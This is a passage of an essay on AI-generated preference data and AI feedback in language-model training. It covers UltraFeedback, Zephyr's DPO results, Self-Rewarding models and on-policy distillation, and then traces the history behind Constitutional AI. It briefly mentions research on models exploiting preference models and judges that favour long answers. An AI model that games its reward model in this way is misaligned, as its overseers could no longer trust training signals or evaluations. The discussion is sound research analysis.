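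For each instruction, the team picked four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to Alpaca. They also put a written principle before each request to make the answers more varied, an idea they took partly from SELF-ALIGN. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a reason for each score. The team showed it all four answers at once, which made its scoring more consistent. The dataset contains about 340,000 comparisons.

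Cui and colleagues trained a preference model on these scores and used it for reinforcement learning on UltraLM-13B, a LLaMA model already fine-tuned on generated conversations. UltraLM-13B's average win rate on three sets of requests rose from 52.9% to 69.7%. Its average on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning rose only from 63.3% to 64.3%, so the model had mostly learned to give answers that the judge scored higher.

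GPT-4 was also the judge in those comparisons, so the team had people rate a sample. The average win rates were close, at 64.3% according to people and 67.3% according to GPT-4, but the two differed widely on some sets of requests, and in opposite directions. On one set, people put the win rate at 68.1% and GPT-4 put it at 57.1%, while on another the figures were 46.3% and 61.0%.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used the dataset to train Zephyr-7B. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, whose co-authors include Lambert, began with the base model Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned it on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, then trained it on UltraFeedback's comparisons with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The DPO loss for each pair is

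loss = −log σ( β log [π(better | x) / π₀(better | x)] − β log [π(worse | x) / π₀(worse | x)] ).

This is the preference-model loss from the first section, with a different score. A response's score is now β times the logarithm of its probability under π, the model in training, divided by its probability under π₀, the model before DPO. β was 0.1. If training makes the better response 148 times as likely and the worse one 1/148 as likely, their scores are about 0.5 and −0.5. The gap is 1, as it was for the cold rinse and the hot wash.

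Tunstall and colleagues also tested what each step added. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, which rates answers to two-turn questions out of 10, and AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model beats text-davinci-003.

| Training of Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Fine-tuning on generated conversations | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| The same, then fine-tuning on UltraFeedback's top-scored answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
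| Fine-tuning on generated conversations, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the generated conversations. DPO then added 0.36 points on MT-Bench, while its gain on AlpacaEval was smaller than the margin of error. The released model had two more passes of DPO and scored higher, with 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.6% on AlpacaEval.

DPO alone failed largely because the model never learned the format of a conversation. In one sample, it correctly answered a question about overtaking the runner in second place, then kept producing the markers that open each speaker's turn. Comparisons between answers apparently teach a base model poorly when to stop. The untuned GPT-3 in *Unnatural Instructions* also had trouble stopping.

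The third row of the table suggests that a model learns more from a judge's comparisons than from the top-scored answers. But the top-scored answer often came from a weaker model, because GPT-4 was among the four models chosen for only about 4 in 17 of the prompts. We therefore can't tell whether consistently excellent answers would have worked as well as DPO.

### When the judge is stronger than the teacher

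Zephyr's developers trained it first on answers from GPT-3.5 and then on preferences from GPT-4, a much better model. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suspected that this common practice made AI feedback look more valuable than it was. GPT-4's judgements might be making up for GPT-3.5's mediocre answers, in which case developers could simply train on answers from GPT-4.

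The team from Stanford and Toyota Research Institute distinguished the teacher, which writes answers for fine-tuning, from the critic, which compares answers. They took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and trained base models from several families, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek. The set-ups used the same prompts.

| Answers for fine-tuning | Further training | Result |
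|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's, for all prompts | None | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5's, for 10% of prompts | DPO with GPT-4's preferences on the other 90% | Usually more than 10 points above the baseline |
| GPT-4's, for all prompts | None | As good as GPT-3.5's answers plus GPT-4's feedback, or better |
| GPT-4's, for 10% of prompts | DPO with GPT-4's preferences on the other 90% | Little or no better than GPT-4's answers alone |

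The results are win rates on AlpacaEval. The team fine-tuned on only 10% of the prompts before DPO because further examples had added little, which left most of the prompts for feedback. Replacing GPT-4 with Anthropic's Claude as teacher and critic gave similar results.

Imitating GPT-4 worked at least as well as DPO on AI feedback, even though the evaluation should have favoured AI feedback. GPT-4 judged the final answers with the same instructions it had used to label the training pairs, so DPO was training models for nearly the same test.

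Sharma and colleagues suggest an explanation, which they illustrate with a simulation. A model chooses among 100 actions of different value. The teacher usually picks actions around the 80th percentile and the untrained student around the 40th. After feedback, the best new policy is

π(a) ∝ π_s(a) × exp(r(a) / β),

where π_s(a) is the student's original probability of choosing action a, r(a) is the learned reward, and β is again 0.1. If one action's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, feedback multiplies its relative probability by e⁵, or about 148. That is a large increase, but an action the student took once in 100,000 attempts would still be rare, at roughly once in 700. In the simulation, imitating the teacher gave a higher average reward because the student had hardly tried the best actions.

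One of their experiments complicates this explanation. They trained Mistral-7B on comparisons between answers from a fine-tuned Llama-7B, a much worse model. Mistral's win rate was 68.5%, close to the 71.1% it reached with comparisons of its own answers. Training Llama-7B on comparisons of Mistral's answers raised its win rate only from 45.0% to 47.6%. The base model's ability to learn from feedback seems to matter more than which model wrote the answers.

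The broader conclusion that AI feedback adds little is open to several objections. The experiment didn't completely separate the effect of the answers from that of the judgements, because each pair for DPO contained one answer from the teacher and one from the model in training. The team chose this design because it worked better than using two answers from the model. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, it presumably preferred its own answer most of the time, so DPO also trained the model to imitate GPT-4. Tunstall and colleagues also warn that GPT-4 tends to favour models distilled from it, which would help the models trained on its answers.

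The result also depends on having a better model to copy. A company training the strongest model available doesn't have one, and contracts may bar others from training on a competitor's answers. Lee and colleagues got an improvement even when the judge and the starting model were identical, so a stronger critic can't explain that improvement.

AlpacaEval mostly tests helpfulness, and Sharma and colleagues accept that AI feedback may be useful for teaching safe behaviour. It was useful for this in Constitutional AI, even though the judge in the main runs was only a pretrained model. The criticism by Sharma and colleagues is most convincing for the open models of 2023, whose developers combined old GPT-3.5 answers with new GPT-4 scores and attributed most of the improvement to the feedback.

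They don't extend the criticism to human feedback. People find it much easier to choose between two detailed answers than to write one, so human comparisons can be better than human demonstrations. For a language model, writing an answer may take less compute than comparing two, because it has to read both to compare them.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that high-quality preference data improved instruction-following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Using a larger preference model helped by up to 5% in mathematics but only slightly elsewhere. Because a preference dataset includes both answers and labels, the 8% gain can't be attributed entirely to the judge that labeled the answers.

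### Self-Rewarding Language Models

The most direct comparison of generated data and AI feedback uses one model to produce both. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University had Llama 2 70B answer requests, score its own answers and train on the results. They wanted a judge that would improve along with the model, whereas the preference model in RLHF usually stays fixed.

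"Self-Rewarding Language Models" started with two sets of seed data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations written and ranked by volunteers. One contained 3,200 requests with human-written answers. The other contained 1,630 evaluations of answers, written by a fine-tuned Llama. The team kept these evaluations for training only if Llama's scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings.

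After fine-tuning the base model on both sets, the team repeated this loop:

1. A model writes new requests, using the Self-Instruct method with eight examples in the prompt.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model scores each answer out of 5, adding a point for each of five criteria, such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times, and the team averages the scores.
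4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. The team trains the model on the pairs with DPO, and the new version starts the next round.

The self-rewarding loop wasn't quite self-contained. To save time, the team used a fixed copy of Llama 2-Chat to write the requests, and Meta had trained that model on more than a million human annotations. In a small check, each version of the self-rewarding model could also write new requests, so the outside model probably wasn't necessary.

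| Version | Agreement with human rankings | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 65.1% | – | – |
| First, fine-tuned on answers and judging | 78.7% | 9.9% | 1,092 |
| Second, after one round of self-feedback | 80.4% | 15.4% | 1,552 |
| Third, after two rounds | 81.7% | 20.4% | 2,552 |

The model got better at both answering and judging, but most of the improvement in judging came before the self-feedback loop began. The examples filtered by human rankings raised agreement by 13.6 points, and two rounds of self-feedback added another 3.0. Without those examples, the model still improved, but much less. It gave nearly everything a 4, which left only 541 usable pairs for the first round instead of 3,964.

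The wording of the judging prompt mattered even more. The version fine-tuned only on answers agreed with people 65.1% of the time when it added up points for separate criteria, but 26.6% of the time when it chose one of five overall grades, using a prompt from the instruction backtranslation project.

The team also tested whether the model could improve by imitating its best answers, without training on preference pairs. They expanded the fine-tuning data with 11,254 answers that the model had given a perfect score. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the original and lost 30%, so there was no gain. By contrast, after the first round of DPO on a smaller number of self-scored pairs, the model won 55.5% of comparisons with its previous version and lost 11.7%.

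This is consistent with what Sharma and colleagues found, although the two results seem opposed. A model learns little from imitating answers it already tends to write, while a comparison also shows it what to avoid. GPT-4's answers contain things a smaller model would rarely write, so the smaller model can learn more from imitating them. Changing the prompt can have a similar effect without a stronger model. In Constitutional AI and SELF-ALIGN, the principles led a model to write better answers than it would have by default, and training on those answers then changed its default behavior.

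Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary. They ran only three versions of the model and expect the improvement to level off. Answers more than doubled in length, and both human and AI judges tend to prefer long answers, so some of the gain may come from length alone. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small. They suggest that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

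### Methods in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since applied AI judges to more kinds of training. Lambert describes rubric-based rewards as a way to use reinforcement learning where no program can check the answer. A rubric lists what a good response should contain, and a judging model checks the response against it. For the question about red wine on cotton, the rubric might require the response to recommend cold water and warn against heat. Yuan and colleagues used a simple version, with the same five criteria for every request. A developer can instead use a separate rubric for each prompt, and if a model writes these rubrics, the judge depends on generated data for them too.

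On-policy distillation combines the teacher and the critic. In ordinary distillation, the student never sees its own mistakes in training, although it has to continue from them when people use it. On-policy distillation has the student write the text and the teacher evaluate every token. The training signal for a token is

A = log π_teacher(token | text so far) − log π_student(token | text so far).

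If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, A is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it only 0.05, A is about −1.4, and training makes it less likely. The teacher's probabilities take the place of both written answers and stated preferences. Lambert lists Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models trained with new forms of distillation.

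A variant of this method doesn't need a stronger teacher. Cursor used it for Composer 2.5, a coding model based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The model is given a list of common bugs and reviews its own attempts at programming tasks, and Cursor uses the written feedback in training. This resembles the critiques in Constitutional AI, with a list of bugs in place of a list of principles. Cursor combines the feedback with other training signals, such as whether the code is correct, so faulty feedback is less likely to go unnoticed.

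The separate judge can disappear altogether. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified method in which the reward for a response y to a prompt x is

r(y | x) = log π(y | x),

the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives to the response. If one response is twice as likely as another, its reward is higher by log 2, or about 0.69. The paper cites experiments in which rewards of this kind beat trained preference models on reasoning tasks. The method reinforces whatever the model already finds most plausible. That helps if its most plausible answers are usually right, but a confident and consistent mistake would also earn a high reward.

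### Where people still provide labels

Lambert reports that, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems, models now write most of the answers used for fine-tuning because they do it better than most people could at that scale. The datasets have also grown, from about 10 million tokens in Alpaca's to about 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset for training reasoning models.

Academic studies find that AI preference labels work about as well as human ones, yet leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. UltraFeedback gives the companies' view some support. A preference model trained only on GPT-4's scores agreed with human choices 66.8% of the time across four test datasets, and adding existing training data, most of it human-labelled, raised this to 71.0%. Some of the added data came from the same sources as the test datasets, which would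 explain part of the gain.

Lee and colleagues, however, trained on human and AI labels together and got no improvement over human labels alone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes newer work on combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones. More labels from the same AI judge wouldn't correct its biases.

People also still create the test questions and reference answers that developers use to check models and judges. Lee and colleagues recommend treating preferences from trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

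### In what sense the second premise holds

An AI label is training data written by a model, so in the broadest sense the second premise is true by definition. The standard for "usable" can also be low, since labels that agreed with people only 62.7% of the time improved Google's summarisation model.

The premise is more informative if "training data" means prompts and answers for a model to imitate. AI feedback doesn't strictly need a model that can write these, since Lee and colleagues used existing prompts and pairs of responses and generated only the labels. The model being trained did have to write some answers that were better than others, but this is also true in ordinary RLHF.

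The premise mostly holds in practice. A base model usually needs fine-tuning on example answers before it can learn from comparisons, as Zephyr shows, and models can write those answers cheaply, along with far more prompts than people would write. People can also supply both, however, and Yuan and colleagues needed only 3,200 human-written answers to get started. The premise holds historically for Constitutional AI, which used generated prompts, answers and revisions along with AI labels.

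Generated answers and AI judgements make different, separable contributions to training. Answers from a stronger or better-prompted model can teach the student behaviour it rarely shows, while judgements make the better parts of its existing behaviour more common. The two are easiest to separate in methods from 2022 to 2024, where one could usually replace the writer or the judge without changing the other. They are much harder to separate in on-policy distillation, which uses the same teacher probabilities both to evaluate the student's text and to show it what to write instead.

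## Who supplied the abilities: dates, citations and people

The third premise is that academic machine learning supplied both of the abilities that AI feedback needed, following instructions and producing usable training data. This is a historical claim that no experiment can test. The evidence consists of dates, citations and the careers of the people involved, and the dates are the most reliable.

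### The order of events

| Date | Event | Where the work came from |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | First InstructGPT model deployed | OpenAI |
| April 2021 | Natural Instructions | Universities and the Allen Institute for AI |
| September 2021 | FLAN | Google |
| October 2021 | T0 | BigScience, an open collaboration |
| December 2021 | First paper on Anthropic's assistant | Anthropic |
| 4 March 2022 | InstructGPT paper | OpenAI |
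| April 2022 | Paper on Anthropic's RLHF assistants | Anthropic |
| 15 December 2022 | Constitutional AI | Anthropic |
| 19 December 2022 | Unnatural Instructions | Tel Aviv University and Meta |
| 20 December 2022 | Self-Instruct | University of Washington and others |

OpenAI's customers were already using an instruction-tuned model when Natural Instructions, FLAN and T0 appeared, so none of those projects can have been its source. The order is easy to mistake because the FLAN paper came out six months before the InstructGPT paper, and OpenAI gave the date of the first deployment only in a footnote, a year after the fact.

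OpenAI is also less likely to have influenced academic researchers in 2021, because it hadn't explained how it trained the model and they had no published method to copy. The two groups probably arrived at instruction tuning separately, OpenAI because it wanted a more useful product and the academics because they wanted models to generalise to new tasks.

Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions, which used model-generated data, appeared within a few days of Constitutional AI, too late to help with it. Before publishing Constitutional AI, Anthropic had to generate its data, train several models and have crowdworkers compare them, which takes far longer than a few days. Its researchers had also been training on model-written prompts since at least April 2022.

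The dates do allow for influence from earlier academic work. Wang and colleagues trace instruction tuning to a 2020 paper by Orion Weller and others, which came out before the first InstructGPT. Schick and Schütze used GPT-2 to write training data in April 2021, a year before Anthropic reported its model-written prompts. FLAN and T0 also came before all of Anthropic's papers on assistants, so Anthropic's researchers could have learned from them.

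### What Anthropic's papers cite

In December 2021, Askell and colleagues mentioned FLAN and T0 in a single sentence, citing them with two other papers as evidence that fine-tuning on many simple tasks improves a model and gets it to follow instructions. They didn't cite Natural Instructions. They compared the idea to their early training of preference models on public data such as Stack Exchange votes, but didn't connect it with their assistant, which was a base model with a long prompt. For the assistant, they credited observations about how GPT-3 and similar models behave.

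The project they considered closest to their preference-model training was Delphi, a 2021 model that academic researchers had trained to judge ethical questions. They were therefore at least as aware of academic work on training models to judge as of academic work on training models to follow instructions.

In April 2022, Bai and colleagues cited more than 60 works but not FLAN, T0 or Natural Instructions. They named InstructGPT and Google's chatbot LaMDA as the projects most similar to theirs. They wrote that "the only essential steps" in building their assistant were collecting human feedback, training a preference model and running RLHF.

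The Constitutional AI paper cites InstructGPT, but its 26 references again omit FLAN, T0 and Natural Instructions. It also cites three projects with methods "very similar" to its critique and revision stage: OpenAI's self-critiquing models, the work by Scheurer and colleagues on revising text from written feedback, and *Ethical-Advice Taker*. *Ethical-Advice Taker*, an academic project, could have suggested steering a model with written advice, but it gave little reason to think that this would work, because its models hardly responded to ethical advice without extra training.

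The clearest academic contribution to Constitutional AI is chain-of-thought prompting. Jason Wei, Maarten Bosma and Quoc Le, who co-wrote the FLAN paper, also co-wrote the 2022 paper that Anthropic cites for it. Takeshi Kojima and others introduced the prompt "Let's think step-by-step" in another paper that year. Anthropic used this prompt for only one version of its labels, so Constitutional AI also worked without it.

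On generated data, Anthropic cites *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, in which Google researchers trained a model on reasoning it had written. That paper appeared in October 2022, six months after Anthropic itself used generated prompts and two months before Constitutional AI.

### How much a missing citation means

Citations miss a lot of informal influence, as Anthropic's own papers show. The April 2022 paper doesn't cite the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences that RLHF for language models grew out of, even though Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote both. The Constitutional AI paper uses few-shot prompting throughout but doesn't cite *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, even though Brown was the first author of that paper and a co-author of Constitutional AI.

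Constitutional AI doesn't cite FLAN or T0, but Bai, Kaplan and Askell had cited both a year earlier, so they already knew of them. They may have thought the findings irrelevant, or taken them for granted, since researchers often stop citing results that everyone in the field knows.

FLAN and T0 are also indirectly linked to Constitutional AI through a paper by Scheurer and colleagues, which cites T0, FLAN and InstructGPT for the ability to follow instructions. Ethan Perez, who worked on that paper, later co-wrote Constitutional AI, which cites it. FLAN and T0 may have added to Scheurer and colleagues' confidence that instruction following was possible, but the model they used to revise summaries was OpenAI's InstructGPT.

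Traces of FLAN or T0 in Anthropic's method would be better evidence than citations, but they are hard to find. Anthropic doesn't report training its assistants on FLAN's tasks or T0's prompts. Its labelling prompt does list two responses under the word "Options", much as FLAN listed the permitted answers. But multiple-choice questions are much older than either project, and Anthropic had already used lettered choices in its own tests. The missing citations would be weak evidence on their own, but they are stronger because Anthropic documents that the instruction following it used came from pretraining and human comparisons.

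### Where the idea of AI feedback came from

The origins of the alignment methods are easier to document. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others, came out in 2017. People compared pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, a model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. OpenAI later applied the method to summaries and then to InstructGPT.

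Anthropic used RLHF to build the helpful-only model that wrote the critiques and revisions in Constitutional AI. Anthropic's earlier RLHF assistants had started from a model with a distilled prompt. For Constitutional AI, Anthropic skipped the distillation because it no longer seemed to add much, and ran RLHF directly on a pretrained model. The helpful-only model's ability to follow instructions therefore came from pretraining and human comparisons.

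But RLHF came partly from outside the alignment community. Ouyang and colleagues write that the work on summaries drew on earlier research that used human feedback as a reward in translation, dialogue, story generation and other tasks. Much of that research was academic.

In 2018, Christiano and Amodei co-wrote two proposals for how people could supervise an AI whose work they can't check without help.

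The proposal with Buck Shlegeris is called amplification. Suppose an engineer has to decide whether a 500-page accident report supports its conclusion. She splits the problem into smaller questions, such as what the brake tests found. Copies of the current model answer these questions, and she combines the answers. Developers then train the model to produce her combined answer directly. In the next round, a better model helps her, so she can take on a harder problem.

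In debate, the proposal with Geoffrey Irving, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a person decides which made the better case. The engineer might never find the flaw in the accident report herself, but she could recognise it once one model pointed to the page with the contradictory test result.

Askell and colleagues cited both as proposals in which models "train or evaluate each other". A year later, Anthropic cited them again as proposals for scaling supervision, its term for using AI to help people supervise AI with fewer but better human judgements. The first motive Anthropic gives for Constitutional AI is to study simple ways to scale supervision.

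Anthropic also argues that RLHF was already a step in that direction, because a preference model rather than a person scores each response during reinforcement learning. Constitutional AI went further by replacing the human comparisons for harmlessness. It is much simpler than amplification or debate, and it involves people less, since nobody has to look at individual harmlessness comparisons, while a person still has to decide each debate.

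Amplification and debate explain why Anthropic wanted AI feedback, but not where it got a model able to provide it. Both were proposed before GPT-3 existed, and neither included a language model that could criticise a reply. They therefore don't refute the third premise by themselves. The stronger evidence against it is that pretraining and RLHF gave Anthropic a model that could criticise replies.

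### What academic researchers took from the labs

By the end of 2022, academic work on generated data relied heavily on OpenAI. Honovich and colleagues explain why in the introduction to *Unnatural Instructions*. They considered requests from real users "arguably more desirable" than reworked academic datasets, but collecting and answering them takes a live product and a large annotation budget. They had neither, so they used OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which was already instruction-tuned, to generate the requests. Alpaca's creators later did the same with text-davinci-003.

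Self-Instruct generated its data with the untuned GPT-3, but this was also OpenAI's model, and Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's paid service. They also compared their model with InstructGPT. They chose text-davinci-001 as the main comparison because OpenAI had trained that version on human demonstrations, the set-up closest to their own.

They left newer versions out of the academic benchmark because OpenAI had trained those versions on recent user data, and the team thought the models had probably already seen the test questions. Other researchers had presumably sent the questions to OpenAI while testing its models. If so, academic data had reached OpenAI's products without anyone planning it.

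Wang and colleagues also suggested training a reward model to select better generated examples, as OpenAI had done for responses. They complained that companies kept their datasets private and wrote that "the burden now falls on academia" to learn why commercial models worked so well. Self-Instruct was therefore partly a response to InstructGPT, nearly the reverse of the third premise.

The academic work also built on earlier research. For *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich and colleagues took their seed examples from *Super-NaturalInstructions* and some of their sample rephrasings from the prompts written for T0. Both teams cite Schick and Schütze on generating data. Timo Schick was also a co-author of *Unnatural Instructions*, as was Omer Levy, who had tested GPT-2 on crowdworkers' jobs in *The Turking Test*.

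### People with ties to both communities

Daniel Khashabi co-wrote Natural Instructions, *Ethical-Advice Taker* and Self-Instruct. Anthropic therefore cited one of the main figures in academic instruction tuning when it cited *Ethical-Advice Taker*, though for different work.

Samuel Bowman, a professor at New York University, commented on a draft of Anthropic's first assistant paper and later co-wrote *Constitutional AI*. In May 2022, he published *Instruction Induction* with Honovich, Levy and Uri Shaham. It tests whether a model can work out an instruction from a few examples of a task. *Constitutional AI* and *Unnatural Instructions* came out seven months later, four days apart. Bowman connected the two teams, but this doesn't show that either borrowed from the other.

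Before joining Anthropic, Ethan Perez worked on written feedback with researchers at New York University and on model-written test questions at DeepMind. Anthropic lists him and Bowman among the people whose conversations helped develop the ideas in Constitutional AI, and credits the main ideas to Jared Kaplan, in discussion with Yuntao Bai, Amanda Askell and Saurav Kadavath.

Leo Gao co-wrote T0 and was the first author of the paper on the Pile, a free collection of text for training language models. By October 2022, he was publishing with John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI on how models exploit preference models, and Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper cites that work. Researchers behind T0 also supplied Anthropic with pretraining text, though not with instruction tuning. Most of the smaller sources in the text that Anthropic used to pretrain its 2021 models came from the Pile, and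 those smaller sources made up about an eighth of the natural-language text.

Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and went on to run OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to Filan's (2021) introduction of him on the podcast AXRP. By 2021, he was at the Alignment Research Center and was a research associate at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In both its first assistant paper and Constitutional AI, Anthropic thanks him for discussions.

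The labs were also in touch with each other. Leike and Jeff Wu, both main authors on the InstructGPT paper, commented on the draft of Anthropic's first assistant paper. Askell worked on InstructGPT before leaving OpenAI for Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers could therefore have learned about OpenAI's work on instruction following before OpenAI published it.

The answer also depends on how one defines "academic". Counting only universities and non-profit institutes excludes FLAN, which came from Google, and weakens the premise further. If the term covers anything at a major machine-learning conference, it includes InstructGPT and the premise looks much stronger, but it is no longer a claim about which community did the work. The definition used here falls between the two.

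### Would AI feedback have come as soon without FLAN and T0?

Anthropic probably would have developed AI feedback without FLAN or T0. The company had pretrained models, a prompt that made them act as assistants, and human comparisons to train them further. It used a pretrained model to produce the labels in its main runs. No step in its published account depends on a result from FLAN or T0.

The best argument for a delay is that FLAN and T0 gave researchers confidence that a model could learn to do types of task it hadn't been trained on. This wasn't obvious in 2021, and both projects tested it by holding out whole types of task from training. A strong public result can lead a lab to fund an idea. But Anthropic's staff had other reasons to be confident, because several of them had built GPT-3 and seen it perform new tasks from a few examples.

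Large-scale pretraining also explains much of the timing, even if neither community influenced the other. Askell and colleagues wrote that alignment researchers used to have an excuse for not tackling the problem directly, since they had no capable general-purpose AI to study. Large language models removed that excuse. Wang and colleagues attributed progress on instruction following to two key components, large pretrained models and instruction data written by people. OpenAI likewise credited pretraining with most of InstructGPT's abilities.

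Constitutional AI, Unnatural Instructions and Self-Instruct all appeared within six days. This may be because two communities got access to capable base models at about the same time, which made them likely to start similar projects whether or not they read each other's papers.

The same question applies to RLHF, which was the alignment community's own contribution. In a LessWrong post, Christiano (2023) argued that RLHF made little difference to companies' profits at the time, because models trained to imitate good answers were almost as useful, and that others would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. A commenter objected that ChatGPT had just been a huge success and that RLHF was about the only thing separating it from GPT-3. Christiano replied that supervised training on good conversations would have had a similar effect, and that the public would soon have found out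 what language models could do in any case.

The evidence doesn't fully support either side. OpenAI's labelers preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model 73.4% of the time, so RLHF was a clear improvement on imitation alone. But InstructGPT had been the default model for OpenAI's business customers since January 2022 without attracting nearly as much attention as ChatGPT, so RLHF can't explain all of ChatGPT's success. Christiano was also responding to the accusation that his research had sped up the development of dangerous AI, which gave him a reason to see its effect as small.

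His argument applies to AI feedback too. By early 2022, developers could train a model to follow instructions with human demonstrations, human comparisons or reworked academic datasets. Anthropic thought any model trained to follow instructions could start the critique stage, so if one of these sources had been missing, developers could have used another. FLAN and T0 therefore weren't indispensable, and RLHF may not have been either.

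Academic researchers might eventually have developed AI feedback without the alignment labs. By the end of 2021, they had published models that judged text from a written description, experiments with ethical advice, and training data written by GPT-2. But they had less reason than the labs to combine these into a training method for assistants, and much less money for human comparisons and reinforcement learning on large models. They would probably have taken longer, though nobody can say how much longer.

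### Would open replications have come without Self-Instruct?

Self-Instruct has a stronger claim to have shaped later work. It gave researchers a cheap, well-documented way to generate requests, and Wang and colleagues released the data. Alpaca, SELF-ALIGN and *Self-Rewarding Language Models* all used versions of its method. The 2023 revision of Self-Instruct already listed Alpaca among several projects that had adopted its central idea.

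The timing of Alpaca suggests that open projects were held back by the lack of a base model as good as LLaMA. When Alpaca appeared, Self-Instruct, the method the Stanford team adapted, had been public for almost three months, but Meta had released LLaMA less than three weeks before.

Open assistants would almost certainly have appeared in 2023 even without Self-Instruct, because there were other sources of training data. *Unnatural Instructions* came out a day before Self-Instruct, and Alpaca's creators could have adapted it easily, since both projects generated data with an instruction-tuned OpenAI model. The teams behind Vicuna, Open Assistant and LIMA got their data by other methods.

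SELF-ALIGN is a harder case because its developers wanted to avoid learning from another company's assistant. Self-Instruct showed them how to get hundreds of thousands of varied requests from an untuned model. Without Self-Instruct, they could have shown LLaMA about ten good requests and asked for more, as Anthropic had done in April 2022. The requests might have been less varied and the project might have taken longer, but neither problem would have stopped it.

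### Where the third premise holds

The third premise is false if taken strictly. OpenAI had an instruction-tuned model before the main academic projects appeared, and Anthropic was training on model-written prompts eight months before Self-Instruct.

The models Anthropic used to develop Constitutional AI learned to follow instructions through pretraining and RLHF, and Anthropic generated the extra requests by few-shot prompting its own models. Academic researchers contributed chain-of-thought prompting, some of the pretraining text and many of the benchmarks Anthropic used to test its assistants. FLAN and T0 may also have influenced the team in ways that left no record, but there is no sign that Anthropic depended on them.

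The premise describes the open projects that followed much more accurately. SELF-ALIGN generated its requests with Self-Instruct's method, and UltraFeedback took some of its prompts from a later FLAN collection. Academic researchers had made these resources public, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept their best models private. But UltraFeedback still relied on GPT-4 for its scores, and SELF-ALIGN relied on a base model from Meta and ideas from Constitutional AI.
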